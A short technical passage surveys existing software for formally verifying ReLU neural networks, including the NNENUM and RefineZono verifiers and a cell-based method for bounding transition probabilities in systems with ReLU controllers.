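Much of the software for step 4 already exists. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) describes several network verifiers that combine bounds with splitting. For example, NNENUM propagates sets of states through the network and splits into cases, while RefineZono tightens its bounds with a solver that handles on-off variables. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies a related idea to a transition graph. Its method divides the state space into cells, computes an upper bound on the probability of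 each move between them, and uses a Boolean variable for each of the controller's neurons to represent whether it is on or off.
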